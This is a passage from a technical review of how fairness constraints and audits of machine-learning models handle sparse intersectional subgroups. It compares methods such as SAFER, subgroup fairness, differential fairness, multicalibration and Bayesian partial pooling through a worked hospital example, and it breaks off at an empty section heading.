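The evidence for gaming consists of an argument and a toy calculation. The experiments instead showed the near-zero standard error failure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports that, in a version trained with a Wald-based penalty on the Adult census data, groups with extreme rates and very few positive cases made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty. The effect on the finished models was smaller than this suggests. At similar accuracy, SAFER usually had a somewhat lower certified disparity, but the differences were modest compared with the variation between runs.

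### How SAFER performed

The main experiment used the Adult data. To make groups sparse, the training set had only 4,522 people, and the other 40,700 were used for testing. Race, sex, age and country of origin defined 228 groups, including the marginal groups. The paper gives averages of 19.9 training members and 4.9 positive cases per group, but these are the training totals divided by 228. Each person belongs to 15 groups, so the true averages are about 15 times as high. Many groups were still very sparse. In one set of runs, only 156 of the 228 had at least two positive cases.

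The comparison covered 100 random splits of the data, with three training runs on each. Its measure of accuracy was log loss, the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the actual outcome). Lower is better, and a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.693. The table shows each method's best log loss among the settings that at least halved the unconstrained model's certified disparity.

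| Dataset | Groups | SAFER | Ordinary penalty | Reductions approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 | target not reached |
| COMPAS | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 | target not reached |
| German Credit | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 | target not reached |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.626 |
| Public insurance coverage | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

On Adult, the unconstrained model had a log loss of about 0.334 in a smaller set of runs, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes was 72%. The mean was 68% with SAFER and 66% with the ordinary penalty, so SAFER lost less accuracy, but still a noticeable amount.

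The reductions approach did badly. On Adult, its lowest certified disparity was 0.034, above the unconstrained model's 0.020. Fairness overfitting could explain this, but some of the older methods did not use the same neural network as SAFER, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The gate may explain little of the result on Adult. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* removed SAFER's components one at a time and found that the steep curve mattered most on Adult. At a very low certified disparity, log loss was about 0.43 with the curve and 0.57 without it. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS and reduced accuracy on Adult only at larger penalty weights. The ordinary penalty used raw probabilities, so its disadvantage probably comes from that choice at least as much as from not accounting for significance.

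German Credit is the clearest case for the gate. It has only 1,000 people, and the audit certified an average of 0.3 violations among about 31 groups in the unconstrained model, so there was almost nothing to fix. With the gate, log loss stayed at about 0.53 up to a penalty weight of 20. Without it, a penalty of that weight removed differences that were mostly noise and left the model with no predictive value. Its log loss was 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance of being a good credit risk. Giving everyone a 70% chance, the actual share of good risks, would have scored 0.61.

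However, the same penalty weight puts a different amount of pressure on the model with and without a gate. Without the gate, log loss was still 0.53 at a weight of 1, and a well-tuned ordinary penalty nearly matched SAFER in the table. On this dataset, the gate mainly protected against choosing too large a weight, which is useful because developers with sparse groups have little reliable data for choosing the weight.

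### Real disparities that SAFER leaves alone

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a small group may have a real disparity that the data are too sparse to establish, and that SAFER then does not push the model to reduce it. In further simulations, every group of interest had a TPR 15 points below the reference group's, but the gap was statistically significant in only 9% of groups with about five positive cases, compared with 52% of groups with about 30 and 95% of groups with about 120. A less strict significance level would protect more small groups but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

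In the simulation described earlier, though, even the smallest groups benefited. For the 12 groups with about six positive cases each, SAFER reduced the gap on new people by 7.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary penalty at similar accuracy. A likely explanation is that all the disadvantaged groups had the same problem, so changes that helped the larger ones also helped the smaller ones. A small group with a unique problem would not benefit in this way. If the hospital's model missed three of the five Black women for a reason that affected no one else, the gate would stay nearly closed and SAFER would do little to correct the problem.

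### Constraining only the larger groups

A simpler way to avoid fitting noise is to leave small groups out of the constraint. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this by setting a minimum group size. Its main target is a strong form of demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group.

They justify the minimum with a bound on how much a model's fairness in the sample can overstate its fairness in the population. For common kinds of model, the bound is roughly proportional to

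√[ln(number of groups)/size of the smallest group]

Going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises this quantity by a factor of 1.7, while reducing the smallest group from 100 members to 5 raises it by a factor of 4.5. A constraint can therefore cover many groups reliably, as long as none of them is tiny.

Dropping small groups could leave their members with no protection, so Kim and colleagues always include the marginal groups and usually the combinations of two attributes. They argue that fairness across intersections does not ensure fairness across marginal groups when some intersections are sparse. The bound is consistent with this but does not prove it, and the intersections in their numerical example look fair only because of how the gaps are weighted, not because the groups are sparse. The model selects 90% of people in two groups of ten and 10% in two others, so every group is 40 points from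 the overall rate of 50%. The measure of intersectional fairness multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, a quarter, which gives 0.1, while the marginal gap on one attribute is 0.4.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first step trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to transform the main model's scores so that they match a weighted combination of people's group memberships as closely as possible. This step adjusts the transformation and the weights together, hence the term "doubly regressing." The second step changes the main model to make the match worse while keeping its predictions accurate. One discriminator covers all the groups, so the method scales well. In a test with artificial data, increasing the number of groups from 16 to 16,384 added only 27% to the running time.

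The hardest of the four datasets describes 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. Eighteen two-valued attributes allow 262,144 full intersections, of which 1,180 occur. Only five of these contain more than 1% of the communities, the minimum size in the main experiment, so the constraint excluded the other 1,175 and relied on broader groups to cover them. Kim and colleagues found that their method traded off accuracy and marginal fairness better on this dataset than either penalizing marginal gaps alone or using the approach of Kearns and colleagues.

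They also adapted the method to equalized odds and compared it on Adult with FairICP, which was designed for it. Each gap below is the largest among 16 intersectional groups, after weighting each group's gap by its share of positive cases (for TPR) or negative cases (for FPR).

| Method | Accuracy | Weighted TPR gap | Weighted FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.5% | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| FairICP | 80.4% | 0.015 | 0.004 |
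| Doubly regressing | 80.4% | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

The constraint made the gaps much smaller, but it also removed roughly half of the model's accuracy gain over predicting a low income for everyone. That baseline is about 75% accurate because about three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less.

Including a small group in the constraint did not guarantee fairer treatment for it. Kim and colleagues compared gaps on new data with and without the constraint. The gaps consistently narrowed for large groups, and for medium-sized groups if the minimum group size was not too high. For small groups, the improvements centred on zero or were negative at every minimum size they tried.

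For equalized odds, a developer would need to set the minimum group size by counting positive cases for the TPR and negative cases for the FPR. The hospital's Black women would easily pass a 1% threshold based on membership alone.

### Exact constraints

The methods described so far only approach their fairness targets through many small adjustments. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, instead give the constraints to a solver that must satisfy them. Mixed-integer optimization handles problems in which some quantities are whole numbers, such as yes-or-no decisions. With enough time, a solver can find the best model of a given type and prove that no better one exists.

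Writing out a constraint for every group would be impossible, since one of their datasets has 56 million possible groups. Their algorithm adds constraints only when it needs them:

1. Find an accurate model that satisfies the constraints added so far.
2. Search for the group with the largest violation, or for any group above the limit.
3. If there is one, add a constraint for that group and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

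Němeček and colleagues tested this on five prediction tasks with 2018 census survey data from California, using 10,000 people for training, 10,000 for testing and a time limit of four hours. They trained simple linear models, which are easier for people to inspect than neural networks. No run needed constraints on more than 47 groups. The models kept to the limit almost exactly on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On the test data, violations were often slightly above the limit but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. The method therefore enforces the limit exactly only on the training sample, and only if the search in step 2 doesn't run out of time before finding a violation.

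In a separate test, the solver also found groups with larger violations than those found by the search method of Kearns and colleagues, so a model could pass an audit by the older method and still break the limit.

None of this shows that exact constraints work for sparse groups, because the constraint in these experiments hardly applies to them. It adopts the weighting of Kearns and colleagues:

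(the group's negative cases as a share of everyone) × |group's FPR − overall FPR| ≤ 0.01

A group whose negative cases make up less than 1% of the sample satisfies this constraint whatever its FPR. If they make up 2%, the group's FPR could differ from the overall rate by 50 percentage points. Under an equivalent constraint on FNRs, the hospital's five positive cases among Black women would make up 0.05% of patients, so the model could miss all five and still satisfy the constraint.

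Without the weighting, exact enforcement would have the opposite problem. The FNR for the five Black women who need care can only be a multiple of 20%, so a solver with a five-point tolerance would have to bring every other group within five points of one of those multiples. It could miss one Black woman, for an FNR of 20%, and find 20 more White women and 6 more Black men, lowering both groups' FNR from 30% to 25%. Finding those patients might be worth the extra false alarms. But the 25% target would depend on the sample having five Black women who need care, and would change if there were four or six.

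## Fairness definitions designed for many subgroups

Size weighting is one of several ways to define fairness for many groups. These definitions treat the hospital's five positive cases among Black women very differently.

### Subgroup fairness

The size-weighted definition is called subgroup fairness. Kearns and colleagues wrote it out for selection rates and FPRs, and they note that FNRs work the same way. For FNRs, it requires of every group that

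(the group's positive cases as a share of everyone) × |group's FNR − overall FNR| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. The hospital's overall FNR is 26.9%, or 27.2% if the model misses all five Black women.

| Group | Weight | Gap from overall FNR | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.08 | 1.9 points | 0.00149 |
| White women | 0.04 | 3.1 points | 0.00125 |
| Black men | 0.012 | 3.1 points | 0.00038 |
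| Black women, none missed | 0.0005 | 26.9 points | 0.00013 |
| Black women, all five missed | 0.0005 | 72.8 points | 0.00036 |

Multiplying a weighted gap by the 10,000 patients converts it to a number of people. The model misses 15 fewer White men than it would at the overall rate. If it missed all five Black women, it would miss only 3.6 more than at the overall rate. Under subgroup fairness, a two-point advantage for White men is therefore a violation about four times as large as missing every Black woman who needs care.

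The reason for the weight is statistical. If Black women's true FNR is 30%, an estimate from five cases has a standard error of 20 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.0005 reduces that to 0.01 points. Kearns and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error in every weighted gap is at most about

√[(complexity of the models and groups) × ln(m)/m]

where m is the number of people in the whole sample. The size of the smallest group does not appear, so the definition can cover a huge or even infinite collection of groups, provided that simple rules define them. Some restriction on the groups is unavoidable. Otherwise, as Kearns and colleagues point out, a critic could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

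Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weight makes unfair treatment of minorities in particular count for less. In their example, a model selects 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. The weighted gap is 0.063 if the minority is a tenth of the population and 0.007 if it is a hundredth, although the model treats each minority member just as badly in both cases.

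They also found that meeting the limit for every intersectional group doesn't guarantee meeting it for groups defined by a single attribute, which are larger and so have larger weights. On the COMPAS data, the worst weighted gap was 0.060 across combinations of race and gender but 0.066 for gender alone. An auditor who wants to protect women as well as Black women has to include both groups in the audit.

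### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues proposed differential fairness, the measure in Maheshwari and colleagues' experiments, as an alternative without weights. It limits the ratio between any two groups' rates:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(prediction | group i)/P(prediction | group j) ≤ e^ε

This must hold for every pair of groups and for both predictions. When all the rates are equal, ε is zero. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of −ln(0.8), or 0.223, except that the rule applies only to the favourable outcome. The definition takes its form from differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, and has a similar meaning. If ε is small, someone who learns that a person got a loan learns little about that person's race or gender.

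Foulds and colleagues chose to compare selection rates, not error rates, in the original definition. They reject the inframarginality argument that differences in risk or merit can justify unequal outcomes, because they see many of those differences as products of poverty, racism and other disadvantages. Gohar and Cheng report that Morina and colleagues have since extended the same formula to equal opportunity and equalized odds, which compare error rates.

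If differential fairness holds for the smallest intersections, it also holds for every marginal group. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for subgroups of women, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates. In an admissions example from the paper, ε is 1.51 for combinations of gender and race, 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender.

However, the definition needs enough data on each group. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that applications often involve only two or three attributes and between 4 and 32 groups, for which sufficient data are often available. That may be true for selection rates, but it is less convincing for error rates. The hospital has only four groups, yet it has just five cases for estimating Black women's FNR.

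To avoid zeros, Foulds and colleagues add a small number of imaginary cases, or pseudo-counts, to each group. With one for each possible result, the estimated FNR is

(missed positive cases + 1)/(all positive cases + 2)

This matches the flat prior in the size-adaptive test, so 0/5 again becomes 1/7. The table shows how giving every group the same pseudo-counts affects ε at the hospital.

| Black women missed | Smoothed FNR | ε for the hospital |
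|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 14% | 0.75 |
| 1 of 5 | 29% | 0.19 |
| 2 of 5 | 43% | 0.54 |
| 3 of 5 | 57% | 0.82 |
| 4 of 5 | 71% | 1.05 |
| 5 of 5 | 86% | 1.66 |
| No positive cases | 50% | 0.69 |

At a limit of 0.223, the model passes only if it misses exactly one Black woman. Smoothing makes the ratio finite when the model misses none, but that result still counts as a violation. As the last row shows, if the sample contained no Black women who needed care, the formula would still give them an FNR of 50%, the highest of the four groups, and the model would fail because of a group with no positive cases.

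*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) tested smoothing on US census data with eight protected attributes. With samples of 2,000 people, the smoothed estimates hardly changed when the true disparity changed, so they mostly reflected the chosen pseudo-count. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) takes a more elaborate approach, using statistical models to estimate the rates of sparse groups.

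Foulds and colleagues also trained neural networks with a penalty on ε, calculated from average predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. On the Adult data, the penalty reduced the largest ratio between groups from 5.2 to 1.5 when measured with those probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.0 when measured with actual decisions. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. The results were better on COMPAS, where the ratio for actual decisions fell from 2.5 to 1.2 and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The COMPAS experiment had fewer groups because it used only race and gender, while the Adult experiment also used nationality.

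### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, leave error rates alone and ask for accurate risk estimates in every group. A model is multicalibrated if, for each group S in a chosen collection and each predicted risk v,

|v − average true risk of the members of S with predicted risk v| ≤ α

The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group and covers only groups above a minimum share of the population. The groups can overlap and don't have to involve race, gender or any other sensitive attribute.

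Ordinary calibration for a few large groups is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the hospital's model gives every Black woman a risk of 0.5%. This correctly predicts five cases among 1,000 women, so the model is perfectly calibrated for Black women. But no Black woman would reach a reasonable threshold for follow-up care, and the model would miss all five who need it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worry that this could happen through neglect, if training focuses on groups where there is more to gain. Multicalibration would rule it out if some identifiable set of Black women, such as those with a particular symptom, had a higher risk and was large enough to count as a group.

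The training method works by repeated correction:

1. Start with any set of predictions.
2. Look for a group and a predicted risk at which the average prediction is too far from the observed outcomes.
3. Shift those predictions to match, and return to step 2 until no such group remains.

These corrections move the predictions closer to the true risks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to prove that a developer can make any existing model multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, and that accuracy improves if the corrections are large. Constraints on error rates don't come with this guarantee. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, though it grows faster as the minimum group size shrinks.

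Multicalibration also uses more of the data, because a calibration check compares predictions with outcomes for everybody, while an FNR depends only on positive cases. If the model's average prediction for the 1,000 Black women were 5%, the hospital would expect 50 of them to need care, and the 995 who do not would be evidence that the predictions were too high. The observed base rate of 0.5% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 20 points for an FNR of 30% based on five cases.

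This advantage is smaller than it looks when the outcome is rare. Five cases among 1,000 women are consistent with a true base rate from 0.16% to 1.16%, a sevenfold range. The tolerance α is also an absolute amount. A model that gave every Black woman a risk of zero would be wrong by half a percentage point on average. It would satisfy multicalibration at a tolerance of one point but miss every Black woman who needed care.

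Small errors in risk estimates can hide large differences in FNR even if the model flags some people. Suppose the hospital's model gives its 25 flagged Black women a risk of 20% and the other 975 a risk of zero. These estimates match the test data exactly. If the unflagged women's true risk is 0.3%, the model will miss about 2.9 patients for every five it finds. Its FNR for Black women is then 37%, although none of its risk estimates is off by more than 0.3 percentage points.

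Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't consider the lack of a constraint on FNRs a defect. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city. Yet at a 50% cutoff, the forecaster would predict rain every day in the first city and never in the second, for FNRs of 0% and 100%. They similarly argue that a genetics company should not lower its estimates of Tay-Sachs risk for Ashkenazi Jews, among whom the disease is much more common, to equalize errors, but that it should not rely on ancestry alone either.

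These examples assume that the model uses all the relevant information and that the records are accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that multicalibration may offer no meaningful protection if a group has too few examples or if the available attributes cannot identify its qualified members. It also does not correct unfairness in the data.

### Probable intersectional fairness

Molina and Loiseau question whether a model must be fair to every subgroup, however small. They suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is still fair to an extent, and that its owner could perhaps compensate that person directly. If the model were later applied to more members of the affected group, its fairness score would worsen.

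They measure the disparity between two groups by the logarithm of the ratio of their rates, as differential fairness does. To see how common large disparities are, imagine choosing a prediction at random and then two people who received it. A model is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if

Pr(disparity between the two people's groups > ε) ≤ δ

Molina and Loiseau present this definition for selection rates but note that it adapts to other criteria. For FNRs, both people are drawn from the positive cases. At the hospital, with ε set at 0.223, 0.75% of pairs exceed the limit when the model misses none of the five Black women who need care, and 0.74% do when it misses all five. The model passes at a δ of 1% either way, so the definition is almost unaffected by how the model treats these women. An FNR of zero causes no problem, however. It makes the ratio of FNRs infinite, but that ratio counts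 only when a missed Black woman is drawn, and there are none.

The second aim of the paper is to learn about intersectional groups from marginal ones, which have more data. Suppose the protected attributes are statistically independent of one another, both overall and among people with the same prediction. Molina and Loiseau prove that in this case

largest intersectional disparity ≤ sum of the largest marginal disparities

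The hospital's marginal disparities in FNR are 0.144 for gender and 0.077 for race. If race and gender were independent in this sense among positive cases, no intersectional group's FNR could be more than 1.25 times another's. But women are a third of the White positive cases and only 4% of the Black ones, so the assumption behind this bound is badly wrong.

A more general bound drops the assumption and adds a correction, 2√2 × s/√δ, where s measures how far the attributes are from independence. For the hospital's positive cases, s is about 0.45. With δ at 10%, the bound guarantees only that at least 90% of pairs have a ratio below about 70. In the data, more than 99% of pairs have a ratio below 1.25. Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective" and value them mainly for explaining how marginal and intersectional fairness relate.

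Their practical suggestion is more promising. An auditor adds up the marginal disparities to get an approximation instead of a guarantee, and combines attributes wherever the data allow. With four attributes, for instance, there may be enough people to measure two pairs jointly but not all four together. On the census data, this method gave reasonable estimates even with 2,000 people. It can't help the hospital, which has only two attributes, because combining them leaves the same five cases.

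### Worst-group criteria and conditional value-at-risk

Worst-group criteria judge a model by the group it treats worst, however small that group is. The α-intersectional score with α set to 1 is one example. Another is the largest gap between any group's rate and the average rate. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, proved that no test can reliably distinguish a largest gap of zero from one of at least ε unless the sample size is at least of the order of

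number of groups/ε²

This holds even if all the groups are the same size. Twenty binary attributes produce more than a million groups, so most organizations cannot audit that many attributes.

They propose relaxing the criterion with conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst outcomes instead of taking the single worst one. The auditor gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses a share t of the total weight to examine. The score is

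(1/t) × the largest possible sum of (weight × gap) over groups whose weights add up to at most t

With 100 equally weighted groups and t at 10%, the score is the average of the ten largest gaps. If t is small enough to include only one group, the score is the largest gap again.

The average can never exceed the largest gap, so a high score means that some group has a large gap. But a group can also have a large gap when the score is low. If a model treats one of 100 groups worse by 50 points and the rest alike, the average gap over the worst ten groups is only about 5 points.

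In return, the test needs far less data. For a fixed t and ε, the necessary sample grows with the square root of the number of groups, which turns a million into a thousand. The method achieves this by not estimating each group's rate separately. It estimates

weighted average of the squared rates − (weighted average rate)²

This is the variance of the rates across groups, and it is zero when they are all equal. A group's squared FNR is the chance that the model misses two positive cases drawn at random from it. Two positive cases are therefore enough for a group to contribute something, and the noise largely cancels out over many groups. (The paper uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal FPRs, but the mathematics is the same for FNRs.)

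With only four groups, averaging cancels out little of the sampling error. Suppose the hospital weights its groups equally, averages over the worst two and tests for a gap of ten points. The test reports a violation if the model misses none of the five Black women or if it misses three or more. If their true FNR were 30%, close to everyone else's, the test would still report a violation 33% of the time.

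An auditor who can choose whom to sample needs even fewer people. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the necessary sample size does not depend on the number of groups if the auditor can obtain two people from any group on request and no group has too large a weight. For FNRs, however, those two people must be positive cases, and at a base rate of 0.5%, finding them would mean checking the true outcomes of about 400 people per group.

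### Three requirements for a definition

Himmelreich and colleagues set out three requirements for judging fairness definitions of this kind. The first, minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, particularly groups that have faced discrimination. It requires equal protection for these groups but not extra protection.

Subgroup fairness clearly fails because its limit varies by group. With γ at 0.002, White men's FNR at the hospital could differ from the overall rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, while Black women's could differ by any amount. Differential fairness and worst-group criteria pass because they apply the same limit to every group. Probable intersectional fairness also applies one limit, but it exempts a share δ, and only small groups can fit within that share.

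Himmelreich and colleagues do not assess multicalibration, which is a harder case. Multicalibration applies the same tolerance to every group it covers, but it excludes groups below the minimum size. That tolerance is also much more lenient where the outcome is rare. An error of one percentage point is minor for White men, whose base rate is 20%, but it is twice the base rate for Black women.

The second requirement is that a definition should apply one concept of fairness consistently. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that probable intersectional fairness fails this requirement because it demands equality but permits severe discrimination against a small number of people. Conditional value-at-risk seems to have the same problem, since averaging can hide a large gap affecting one group. Of the three requirements, this is probably the weakest basis for an objection, because every usable definition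 tolerates some departure from equality. Who bears that departure matters more, and the first requirement already covers that.

The third requirement is that a definition should not reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate the data problem with a model that is right for 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, which they misprint as 0.014. The correction strengthens their argument, because the weighted gap grows twentyfold instead of doubling. (The overall rate would also fall as the group grew, so a full calculation gives about 0.11.) The model is no worse than before, but it now fails the definition at any tolerance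 between the old and new gaps. In experiments on standard datasets, they found that the weighted definition appeared to discourage data collection.

A defender of subgroup fairness could reply that the weight is meant to be the group's share of the population, not of the dataset. Collecting more data from everyone would not change that share, and an auditor who oversampled a small group could correct for the oversampling. This resolves the arithmetic objection, but in practice developers usually calculate the weight from whatever data they have, which often underrepresents disadvantaged groups.

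Smoothed differential fairness has a similar problem. Suppose the hospital's model missed every Black woman who needed care. ε would be 0.98 with one positive case, 1.66 with five and 3.66 with fifty. A developer who suspected that the model failed a group would therefore have a reason not to collect more data on that group. If the model treated the group well, more data would usually lower ε.

Multicalibration best meets the other half of this requirement, since a model that predicted everyone's true risk would satisfy it exactly. A model that made no errors would also satisfy the versions of the other definitions that use error rates. The original definition of differential fairness compares selection rates, so when base rates differ between subgroups, a developer may have to make some predictions wrong on purpose to meet it.

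### The case for weighting by size

The main defence of size weighting is that without it, nobody can verify that a model is fair to every group. Kearns and colleagues describe both the tolerance and the weight as necessary for statistical estimation. Němeček and colleagues chose the weighted definition for the same reason in 2026. They accept that neglecting small groups is a shortcoming but see merit in evaluating every group that can be evaluated. Foulds and colleagues also mention an ethical defence, that a utilitarian could prefer to reduce unfairness for a large group, even at the expense of smaller ones.

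Five cases are too few to check an unweighted limit on Black women's FNR, so the statistical defence is right on that point. But the weight uses the wrong quantity, because uncertainty about a group's FNR depends on its number of positive cases, not on their share of all patients. If the hospital had records for 10 million patients in the same proportions, it would have 5,000 Black women who needed care and could measure their FNR to within about 1.3 percentage points. The weight would still be 0.0005, so at a tolerance of 0.002 the model could miss all 5,000 and pass.

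The weight also combines the size of a disparity with the number of people it affects, so a group can pass either because its error rate is close to everyone else's or because the group is too small for its error rate to matter to the score. Hypothesis tests, which Himmelreich and colleagues prefer, depend on the number of people observed in a group instead of its share. Reporting each group's unweighted gap along with its uncertainty also lets an auditor say that the hospital doesn't know how well its model serves Black women, which a weighted gap of 0.00013 conceals.

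## Borrowing data from other groups

The hospital can reduce its uncertainty about how well the model works for Black women without examining more of them. Its test set includes 1,320 positive cases among other patients, and if the model works similarly for everyone, those cases are evidence about Black women too. Partial pooling uses this evidence by combining a group's own rate with the rates of related groups. The more data the group has, the more weight its own rate gets.

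### A prior worth ten positive cases

The calculation starts with a prior, which expresses what an auditor believes about Black women's FNR before seeing their results. Suppose the auditor expects it to be about 30%, the rate for White women and Black men, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten positive cases. This amounts to adding ten imaginary cases with three misses. (Formally, the prior is a Beta(3, 7) distribution, and updating it with binomial data gives another beta distribution.) The pooled estimate is

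(imaginary misses + observed misses)/(imaginary cases + observed cases)

With no misses in five cases, the estimated miss rate is (3 + 0)/(10 + 5), or 20%. The 95% interval runs from 5% to 43%, compared with 0% to 52% for the exact interval. The table shows how the estimate depends on the strength of the prior.

| Prior worth | None of five missed | Three missed | All five missed |
|---|---|---|---|
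| No prior | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 cases | 9% | 51% | 80% |
| 5 cases | 15% | 45% | 65% |
| 10 cases | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 20 cases | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| 100 cases | 29% | 31% | 33% |

The smoothing in differential fairness and the flat prior in the size-adaptive test are both weak priors of this kind. Each is centred on 50% and carries as much weight as two observed cases.

Whether the hospital's model passes the four-group check now depends on the prior. At a five-point tolerance, the estimate must reach 25%. With no misses, it does so only if the prior has the weight of at least 25 positive cases. The auditor's expectation would then have at least five times the weight of the hospital's evidence.

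The right strength for the prior depends on how much the groups' true FNRs differ. A prior worth ten cases suits a standard deviation of about 14 points, but if the standard deviation is 5 points, the prior should be worth about 83 cases. Empirical Bayes methods estimate this spread from the observed rates. With the formula that Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Black women's own results get 2% of the weight, and their estimated FNR is 27%. The weight is this low because the hospital's three larger groups have similar FNRs, so the formula estimates that the groups differ little. However, three groups provide little evidence about how far a fourth could differ.

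### Regression with an interaction term

A regression model can choose the centre of the prior by using what race and gender each contribute. For the hospital, the model could be

log-odds of a miss = a + b × Black + c × woman + d × (Black and woman)

where the log-odds is ln[FNR/(1 − FNR)]. The last term is the interaction, which captures whatever is distinctive about Black women. Without it, the model is additive. White women's odds of a miss are 1.29 times White men's, and so are Black men's. Multiplying the odds by both factors gives Black women an FNR of 36%, based on the other three groups alone. If d can take any value, the model instead reproduces the observed 0%. Partial pooling lets d differ from zero but pulls it towards zero, more strongly when the group is small.

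*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, by the researchers who proposed differential fairness, uses a hierarchical logistic regression to borrow data from other groups. Each group's log-odds can deviate from the additive prediction, and the data determine how large the deviations tend to be. The researchers estimated ε, the measure of differential fairness, from 1% of the Adult and COMPAS data and compared the results with a consensus estimate from the full data. The table gives the average deviation from that consensus.

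| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed rates | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Additive Bayesian regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

The hierarchical model reduced the deviation from the consensus by 84% on Adult and 27% on COMPAS. The additive model did even better on COMPAS, although it cannot represent interactions. The neural network did worse than no pooling, so the choice of model matters. The consensus was the median of all the models' estimates, so this test measured stability more than accuracy. The test also used the rates at which people received each prediction, which are based on more data than false negative rates (FNRs) would be.

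Herlihy and colleagues did test their method, structured regression, on false negative rates (FNRs). It fits a regression to the groups' observed rates, using predictors that include race, gender, age, medical details averaged over each group, and a separate term for every intersectional group. A penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the observed rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

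Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the whole population, so they knew the true rates. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and estimated six measures for 32 groups. A quarter of the groups had fewer than ten admissions in a sample. They found that structured regression was much more accurate than the observed rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, though they plot the errors without stating a percentage reduction. Empirical Bayes and another simple shrinkage formula did about as well. Structured regression also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower while keeping them reliable.

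Even so, the FNR intervals stayed wide, and the data showed no detectable FNR difference between groups. Herlihy and colleagues sensibly conclude that the samples were too small to settle the question and do not treat the result as evidence of equal performance.

### Multilevel models from health and education research

Partial pooling has a longer record outside machine learning. Researchers use it in clinical trials to estimate how well a treatment works in each subgroup, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that this use already appears in regulatory guidance. Researchers who study intersectional inequality use a version called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Like the hierarchical regression above, it adds a deviation for each intersectional group to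 the separate effects of race, gender and other attributes.

In *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024) tested MAIHDA against a regression that included every interaction term and did not pool data across groups. They simulated thousands of datasets based on college students' scores on a physics test marked out of 100, with 20 groups defined by race, gender and whether a parent had a degree.

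| Students in the dataset | Average error without pooling | Average error with MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

The error fell by 31% in the smallest datasets and 13% in the largest. The smallest datasets contained, on average, fewer than four Black women whose parents had no degree, and MAIHDA reduced the error in their estimated score from 9.3 points to 4.9. With pooling, estimates for a group of five students had about the same error as estimates for a group of 20 without it.

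These gains may not carry over to FNRs, because a test score carries more information per person than a yes-or-no result. In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) simulated yes-or-no outcomes for 192 groups. With 2,000 or 5,000 people, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the intersectional methods usable in practice, but it did no better than an additive model (a regression with no interaction terms). It had so little data on each group that it shrank away nearly all the deviations from the additive estimates. With 50,000 people, about 260 per group, it was more accurate than the additive model. The hospital has five positive cases among Black women, so any pooled estimate for them would be close to an additive one.

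### Borrowing through patients' medical records

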